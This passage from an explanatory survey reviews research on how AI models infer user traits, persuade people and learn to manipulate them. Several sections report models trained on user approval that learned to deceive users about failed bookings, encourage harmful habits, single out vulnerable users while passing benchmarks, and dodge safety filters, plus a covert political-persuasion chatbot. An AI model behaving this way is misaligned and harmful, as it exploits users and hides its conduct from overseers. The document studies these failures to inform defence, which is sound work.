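But the assistant now holds a record of Greg's illness, and other people may be able to learn about the illness without seeing the record. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called UMPeek, which infers what an assistant has stored about a user from the assistant's choices. For example, if Greg's assistant shopped for him and always rejected ibuprofen, a seller might guess that he has the illness. Defences that reduce the influence of stored information on the assistant's choices make the attack less successful, but they can also remove useful personalization.

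Inferred traits raise a further problem because the user never chose to share them. Yan and colleagues cite research in which dialect alone led models to propose harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs. A dashboard would let users see and correct such inferences, but Holmov and colleagues warn that anyone with access to the model could use the same methods to profile people. Deleting a stored memory doesn't prevent these inferences, since the model can infer the same trait again from the wording of the next message.

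## Persuasion with a model of the listener

An assistant that can infer what a user believes and fears could use that knowledge to change the user's mind. The hypothesis is that a model which predicts a listener's objections and feelings can choose the words most likely to move that person. It would use the method already described for choosing between drafts, but with the change in the listener's belief as the score:

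$$S = b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}},$$

where $b$ is how strongly the listener agrees with a claim. Slater and colleagues' players created beliefs by arranging events, whereas this persuader has only words.

Predicting how people in general react may already help. Knowing the individual adds something only if different people need different arguments. With $s(a, m)$ for the shift that argument $a$ produces in a listener whose user model is $m$, the gain from knowing $m$ is

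$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\max_a s(a, m)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_m\big[s(a, m)\big].$$

Suppose half of a town's residents drive and half cycle. A safety argument for a new bus lane raises support by 6 points among drivers and 8 among cyclists, while a cost argument raises it by 7 among drivers and 4 among cyclists. A persuader who can't tell drivers from cyclists should use the safety argument on everyone, for an average gain of 7 points. A persuader who can tell them apart will use the cost argument on drivers and the safety argument on cyclists, for an average of 7.5. If the safety argument worked best on both groups, even a perfect user model would not raise the average.

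### A persuader that anticipates objections

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to persuade with the help of such predictions. The persuader argues for a claim with another model, whose prompt makes it start out opposed. For each of its turns, the program does the following:

1. The persuader lists reasons why someone would hold the opposite view, and the program keeps three of them.
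2. A separate predictor reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each reason.
3. The persuader sees the reasons and the estimates, plans in private, and writes its next argument.

In a debate about the American vice presidency, for example, the persuader learns that the listener probably agrees completely that vice presidents help with executive duties (8 out of 8) but is lukewarm about their power to break Senate ties (4 out of 8).

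The persuader learns through reinforcement learning. After each exchange, the listener rates both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4, because language models sometimes agree with both. The program combines the ratings into one agreement score:

$$b = 0.5 + \frac{r_{\text{claim}} - r_{\text{opposite}}}{8}.$$

If agreement rises, the main reward is the rise divided by the largest rise possible, $(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})/(1 - b_{\text{before}})$. Moving a listener from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.33, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 gives the maximum of 1.

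The table shows how far three rounds of argument moved each listener, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of topics. Only Qwen2.5 7B was the listener in training.

| Persuader | Listener | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | With predictions (ToMAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
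| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

Across the three listeners, the Qwen persuader with predictions averaged 17.5 points, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o, a far larger model. With the listener used in training, the predictions added between 4 and 5 points over reinforcement learning alone. They helped less reliably with other listeners. In one case they made the persuader slightly worse, and in another they only brought it back to about its untrained level. The predictor was trained on conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, so it may have been partly a model of that one listener.

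The predictor chose the right one of five attitudes 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing. Its errors made little difference to the persuader, whose average rose only from 19.2 to 19.4 when it was given the listener's actual ratings. But a persuader trained with the list of objections and no estimates averaged 11.9, less than one trained with neither. The benefit evidently came from information about which objections this listener held. The persuader also needed training to use that information, because adding it to the untrained model's prompt made no improvement.

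These results support the hypothesis for listeners that are language models. Human experts read 100 of the conversations, and in 78 of them they inferred the same final attitude that the listener had reported. That shows the ratings fit the transcripts, but people might not find the same arguments convincing.

### Picking the most persuasive of 20 replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

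The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to make a reward model that predicted, from a conversation up to a given point, how much the person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted change.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Training Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did almost nothing, so predicting the reaction to each reply worked better than copying what had succeeded with other people.

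| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Prompt to invent facts, Llama 3.1 405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |
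| Personal information about the listener | +0.43 | – |

Training methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompts by up to 27%. The most effective prompt told the model to give plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend heavily on the listener did worse than the basic prompt: drawing out the person's views at length before arguing, and connecting the issue to the person's moral values.

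Personal information helped very little, and its effect never exceeded 1 point with any of the methods tried. In some conditions the model saw the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In others, the training data or the reward model also included nine facts about the person, such as age, education and party. These results measure only what a profile adds beyond the conversation itself, not the total value of listener modelling, because a reward model without a profile still receives everything the person has typed, including their objections.

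The accuracy column suggests that making models more persuasive can make them much less accurate. Across all conditions, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% with the prompt for facts and 78% with other prompts. This is probably because a model that tries to produce as many claims as possible runs out of well-supported ones. Being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive, since telling Llama to invent facts brought no benefit. The reward model didn't discourage false claims, because it predicted belief change and didn't check facts.

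Models can also predict belief change without special training, though only roughly. *Measuring Models' Manipulation* describes an experiment by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues in which over 1,000 people asked GPT-4o for personal advice. Some of its prompts served interests other than the user's. Four models then read the conversations and estimated what each person believed after the conversation. Their estimates correlated with the actual changes at 0.36 to 0.44. Adding information about the person's background, personality and values didn't consistently improve the estimates.

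### Why personal data seemed to matter more in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for personalization. In 600 short online debates, 900 people argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

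The results are changes in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent, compared with debates between two people who had no such data:

| Opponent | Change in odds (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −15.7 | −42.2 to +23.0 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9 | −16.2 to +77.3 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2 | +26.0 to +160.7 |

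An 81.2% increase in the odds turns an even chance into a 64% chance. But the figure combines the effect of the personal data with that of replacing a person with GPT-4. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of the data for GPT-4, an increase of about 49% in the odds.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this smaller difference was statistically significant. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception, had already inferred from the debates that personalization was crucial. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged an error in the significance test in an *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible with a very large benefit or none.

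Much of the disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues therefore disappears. Each of Salvi and colleagues' four conditions had only 150 debates, too few to measure a modest effect precisely, whereas the 2025 experiments were large enough to detect a gain of less than half a point. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages were little more persuasive than a single generic one.

If the difference is real, the length of the replies could explain it. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences per stage of the debate, so it had to pick an argument, and personal data could help it pick well. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could present many arguments in the same conversation, so predicting which one would work mattered less.

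### Out-arguing debate champions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Most of those studies used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families, and newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

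*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared language models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In text conversations, they moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the models' average.

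The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the listener and what the model would have written instead. They didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and length, and the models tied with the coached debaters. Without these limits, the models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. With the limits, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

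If the models had understood individual listeners much better than the debaters did, they should have kept some of their lead at equal length. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the prompts told the models to provide information, not to work out what each listener needed. But focusing on the listener didn't help human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

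Hackenburg and colleagues mention several reasons why making more claims could persuade more people. One is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Suppose that exactly one of 40 possible claims would move a given listener, and the persuader can't tell which. Twelve claims chosen at random will include it 30% of the time, and 37 will include it 92.5% of the time. A perfect model of the listener would therefore raise the chance of success by 70 percentage points for a persuader who makes 12 claims, but by only 7.5 for one who makes 37. On this account, making more claims can substitute for understanding the listener, and personal data should matter most where messages have to be short, as in advertisements and texts.

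The advantage extended to donations. In another study, some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with Claude increased donations by 21 pence per person, and talking with the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. Claude's prompt included an instruction to explain what donations achieve but, again, none to model the donor.

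Among people who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all of these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied an everyday assistant with a hidden agenda. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting accustomed to it. Participants who already used another assistant could bring over a document describing their preferences.

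For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Outcome | Eight weeks, covert | One conversation, open |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
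| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Words about basic income per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Having few chances to argue explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people the chatbot did reach with its argument. Users whose earlier chats suggested the most opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

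The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. When the covert chatbot had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, its estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is less reliable because the people with such openings may have differed from the rest.

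As a test of the hypothesis, the experiment is more about familiarity with users than about predicting their reactions. The covert chatbot knew each user's position and often their preferences, and users had come to trust it slightly more during the first month. This did not make up for the lack of a sustained argument. But the chatbot followed one fixed instruction and never compared drafts by their predicted effect. A covert persuader with a reward model like Hackenburg and colleagues' might make better use of each chance to persuade, but it would still have to wait for those chances to come up.

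Covert persuasion also harmed the provider. Users of the covert chatbot were more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but the persuasive effect was also small.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A persuader can use a model of the listener honestly or dishonestly. The difference lies in the means, not in how well they work or whose interests they serve. Greg, the invented user with kidney disease, distrusts doctors who warn about painkillers. An assistant might predict that he will take an explanation more seriously than an appeal to medical authority, and so explain how ibuprofen reduces blood flow to the kidneys. This is persuasion, because it gives him a true and relevant reason that he can examine. The assistant would be manipulating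 him if it invented a patient who died, or hid the existence of safer painkillers so that he felt he had no choice but to see a doctor, even though avoiding ibuprofen is good for him.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and calls the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, sets similar limits. Claude may influence people with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The document also includes a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

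The covert chatbot fails this test because it was instructed to avoid arousing suspicion. The open conversation passes more easily and was about ten times as effective, so being honest about a conversation's aim needn't make it less persuasive.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the four, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. It was instructed to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through.

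Opinions moved toward the chatbot in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of the 46 without it. The signals may not account for the whole difference, because the conversations without them also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when sensing was on. After they learned about it, the difference was 0.33 points, but the study found no clear evidence that sensing moved their opinions any less. With so few participants, and with the disclosure always at the midpoint, the study could easily have missed a change.

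The method fails before the disclosure because the prompt required the model to conceal it. After the disclosure, it arguably passes, since the chatbot openly takes the other side, participants know about the sensors, and a human debater also watches the listener's face. But people know that others can see their face and have some control over it, while they can't control their pupils. A general notice about sensors also doesn't tell them which sentence the model changed or why.

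The test works only if the speaker has to disclose the reason for each choice, not just the kind of data it uses. A notice about heart-rate sensors would cover a model that slows down and repeats an explanation because the user's pulse rose. It would also cover a model that detects a rise in pulse when it mentions the user's rent, then stops asking questions and presses the point. The first would bother few people, but the second would bother many, because the model used a moment of stress to get past the user's judgment.

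Even a specific disclosure doesn't show whether the content is true. An assistant could easily admit "I am giving you as many facts as I can," but 38% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were inaccurate when it used that strategy. Listeners can't be relied on to notice. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Existing manipulation detectors don't find the conversations that change people's minds either. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, most of the detectors' scores had almost no correlation with belief change. An assistant needs a separate check for accuracy, whatever it discloses.

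A model may also be unable to disclose the method because it has no information about it. When a reward model picks one of 20 replies, the model that wrote them may have made an honest argument in each, with nothing to indicate that other software would choose the reply most likely to change the listener's mind. Only the company running the system can disclose that. If it doesn't, outsiders can still look for signs of a hidden agenda. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly sending a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers have become more political.

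## When simulated approval is the training goal

In the persuasion experiments, people decided what each model would argue for. A model can also learn to manipulate without such an instruction if its training rewards approval and manipulation wins it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and seem to measure what keeps customers satisfied.

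### What the assistant learned in four settings

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful advice, and repeated this loop:

1. The assistant talks with many simulated users, each with a different problem or request.
2. A second model plays the user and rates the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The program treats the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up, treats the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
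4. Training makes the assistant more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write replies like those in the second.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, suits this kind of feedback because it learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same message.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
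|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit and likes encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Asks for a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Risky choices | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

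In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit had thought about taking medication from work to sell, and wanted someone to tell her it was okay. The trained assistant called her plan clever, described it as a temporary loan, and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some conversations about risky choices, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Each round favoured the most indulgent replies the assistant happened to write, without any special search for harmful ones, and the next round started from the resulting model. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

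The researchers also let a trained therapy model reason privately before answering, to see whether this would stop it from giving harmful advice. It almost never did. The model's reasoning nearly always described the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often included a plan to deceive users for their supposed benefit.

### Singling out 2% of users

Many people who tell a therapist about their drinking don't want encouragement to keep drinking, so the researchers made most of the simulated therapy users prefer sound advice and only a minority approve of harmful replies. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, like those in an assistant's memory. For the minority, the notes mentioned a vulnerability, such as depending too much on the chatbot or being easy to convince.

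Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the highest ratings because harmful replies would displease the other 98%.

The assistant also learned to target vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable. When the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target the vulnerable users faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the assistant could only tell them apart by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations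 with the others.

A test that reports only an average can easily miss targeting. If $h_v$ is the rate of harmful replies to vulnerable users and $h_o$ is the rate for everyone else, the overall rate is

$$H = 0.02\,h_v + 0.98\,h_o.$$

Even if $h_v$ rises from 0 to 1, $H$ rises by only 2 percentage points. Suppose that a developer tests an assistant in 1,000 conversations before and after training, and that 5% of its replies were harmful to begin with:

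| Users | Conversations | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 49 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 69 (6.9%) |

With two independent samples of this size, the rise from 5.0% to 6.9% falls just short of conventional statistical significance. A tester would clearly see the jump from 1 to 20 among vulnerable users, but only if they knew which 20 conversations to look at.

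Public benchmarks may not include any exploitable users. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Scores often stayed about the same, even for models trained entirely with exploitable users. The model that had learned to target 2% of therapy users scored no differently from the original model.

### Two attempted repairs

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have become more confident in a model that was about as dangerous as before.

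Next, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, vetoed conversations became examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user will eventually discover.

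The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that the judge let through. In bookings and risky choices, the judge missed much of the subtler manipulation. In all of these settings, the assistant was still being trained to please the user, and the filter only limited which ways of doing so could earn a reward.

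### Were the users built to be exploited?

One objection is that the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and then found it. The booking tool failed every time. In the setting about risky choices, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of this are unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it will. Their reply relies heavily on the 2% result, which means that a few exploitable users could be enough for manipulation to emerge. Some real users prefer agreement or rate advice before its effects appear, and a few may reward harmful answers on purpose. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators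 in lower-stakes settings.

This reply is convincing for bookings, where the deception doesn't depend on gullibility, because anyone who can't see the failed tool call has reason to thank the assistant for a confirmation. It is less convincing for therapy. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the notes made their vulnerability obvious, and in the experiments with subtler clues, half of the users were vulnerable. Nobody has shown that an assistant would learn to find a rare group from faint clues. The experiments are strong evidence that approval gives an assistant an incentive to target people and that simple training is enough for it to act on that incentive, but they don't show how often this happens in real products.

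### Rewarding a simulated emotion

Other researchers have used simulated approval to train more sympathetic assistants. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, gave each simulated user a personality, a problem, and a private goal for the conversation. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how this person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score $e_T$ divided by 100:

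$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. "Verifiable" here means that the score follows from explicit reasoning about the user's personality, goal and conversation, although the word usually describes rewards such as a program passing its tests. That reasoning can show why a user who wants to hear that she did nothing wrong feels better after hearing it, but it doesn't involve checking whether she did anything wrong.

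Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, with the same model playing the user by default. In everyday small talk, which the training didn't cover, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

Wang and colleagues argue that the assistant didn't simply exploit the reward. Its replies didn't improve just by getting longer, and it used more praise and deep empathy while rarely resorting to advice or problem analysis, which they consider low-effort shortcuts. But praise can also be a shortcut. Of the 500 simulated users in training, 66 wanted the assistant to agree that they weren't at fault and 57 wanted sincere praise for what they had done, together 24.6% of the users.

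*Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit, ran 480 conversations to test the trained models with less cooperative simulated users, such as ones who became increasingly hostile or demanded unconditional validation. The best RLVER model made these users feel better, with a final score of 0.963 compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. However, its replies showed no measurable improvement in tracking users' emotional states. Deeraj S K and colleagues caution that these results apply only to this family of simulators and don't reveal what the model understands internally. The audit also didn't test whether RLVER makes an assistant side with people who are in the wrong.

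### When the assistant can't see who wants validation

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVER's simulated users and varied only the share of users who privately wanted validation: none, 12%, the original 24.6%, or 50%. The assistant never saw a user's goal.

They then gave each copy 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of these posts. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two judge models labelled the replies. When both human annotators gave the same answer, the judges agreed with them at least 96% of the time.

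The original model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault, and copies trained without validation-seekers endorsed 34% to 36%. Endorsement rose by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge, and 4.4 according to the other, for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. In some tests, the poster ended by asking the assistant to say directly whether they were in the wrong. Across the copies trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by an average of 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 points without it. The difference could be due to chance.

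The assistant might have lost its ability to tell who was at fault, or it might still have noticed but become readier to endorse people anyway. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal-detection theory. Let $H$ be the endorsement rate for posters who weren't at fault and $F$ the rate for those who were. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

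$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $d'$ measures how well the assistant separates the two groups and $c$ measures how high its bar for endorsement is. According to the first judge, increasing the share of validation-seekers from none to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ slightly, by 0.12. Applying these changes to the original model's rates gives:

| | Not at fault, endorsed (%) | At fault, endorsed (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
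|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61 | 34 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Implied by 50% validation-seekers | 79 | 50 | 0.81 | −0.39 |

The assistant separates people at fault from blameless people at least as well as before, but it now tells half of those at fault that they did nothing wrong. Teaching it to recognize fault would therefore not solve the problem.

The researchers also tested whether the emotion score itself was the cause. They replaced it with a rating of the whole conversation by another model, which wasn't given the user's goal and whose instructions didn't mention agreement. For posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none shrank only from 17.4 points to 13.1. The rating model could still detect how pleased the user sounded, so its ratings probably reflected the user's preference. A separate judge gives limited protection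 if it treats the user's reactions as evidence of quality.

### Targeting some users or indulging everyone

When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the assistant endorsed at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters who did not seek validation less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points according to the first judge. This resembles the targeting in the therapy experiment.

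A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much whether the goal is visible. Suppose that all the users are at fault and a quarter of them want validation. Compared with pointing out the fault, endorsing a user raises the reward by 0.4 if the user wants validation and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise.

| Policy | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 0 |
| Endorse only validation-seekers | 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.100 |
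| Endorse everyone | 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.1 = +0.025 |

An assistant that can identify the validation-seekers scores highest by endorsing only them. An assistant that can't must choose between the first and third policies, and endorsing everyone scores higher once validation-seekers exceed a fifth of users. In the real experiment the change was more gradual, presumably because how much each kind of answer pleases or annoys people varies with the user and the conflict.

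The opening messages of RLVER's users gave the assistant little information about their goals. Classifying the goals from these messages was right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The assistant also rarely challenged users during training, so it had few chances to learn that some would have liked it. Its rate of endorsing users who wanted to reflect on or analyse what had happened rose from 71% to 92%.

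Many deployed assistants probably fall between these two cases. A new user is hard to classify, but memory and inferred traits can make a familiar user's wishes much clearer. In the therapy experiment with identical openings, the assistant targeted vulnerable users but also gave harmful replies in a fifth of its conversations with the others. Better personalization could therefore protect users who want candour while making those who don't easier to exploit.

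Standard tests also missed the lower bar for everyone, even though it should be easier to detect than targeting. On SycophancyEval, which includes checks on whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, the Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. Scores on a measure of emotional validation didn't rise either, partly because it counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also names the user's fault. The problem showed up only when the test separated people at fault from people who weren't.

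Zhang and colleagues also examined publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did. Kardia-R1's endorsement rate was 64%, up from 30% for its base model. These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because each model's training differed in several ways. The researchers had predicted an increase in two particular models, but only one clearly showed it.

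All the controlled evidence comes from simulated users and judgments about personal conflicts, mostly with one model family. Still, it supports the view that developers should report the mix of simulated users as a training setting, as they should the reward. The researchers suggest adding users who reward being challenged, but they haven't tested this. Making users harder to please may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues got worse results with simulated users who were stricter and revealed less about what they wanted.

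### How a preference for agreement grows

A similar process can happen without simulated users in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's choices between answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes an assistant agree more often with users' false beliefs.

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that the original model agrees with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects it. Agreement earns a reward of $r_1$ and correction earns $r_0$. An idealized version of the training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability of agreement is

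$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta r_1}}{p\,e^{\beta r_1} + (1-p)\,e^{\beta r_0}}.$$

If agreement earns 1 more than correction, the results are:

| Original agreement (%) | After training, $\beta = 1$ (%) | After training, $\beta = 2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Training strengthens a tendency the model already has, so one round has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with the false belief, but repeated rounds can have a large effect. If each round starts from the previous round's model and has the same effect as $\beta = 1$, agreement that begins at 0.1% passes 50% in the seventh round. This may help explain how Williams and colleagues got harmful behaviour from a model that had started out safe.

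Rewards also vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. Under weak training, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong training, the few replies with the highest rewards matter most, so agreement can increase even if corrections have a higher average reward.

The difference in rewards comes from the people who compare answers, but a simple majority in favour of agreement isn't enough to produce it. The usual reward model converts preferences into log-odds. Imagine ten equally likely agreeing replies, each compared with the same correction. People prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth only 1% of the time because it is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are

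$$\frac{9\ln(0.6/0.4) + \ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09,$$

so the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher average reward. Strong objections to a few terrible answers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

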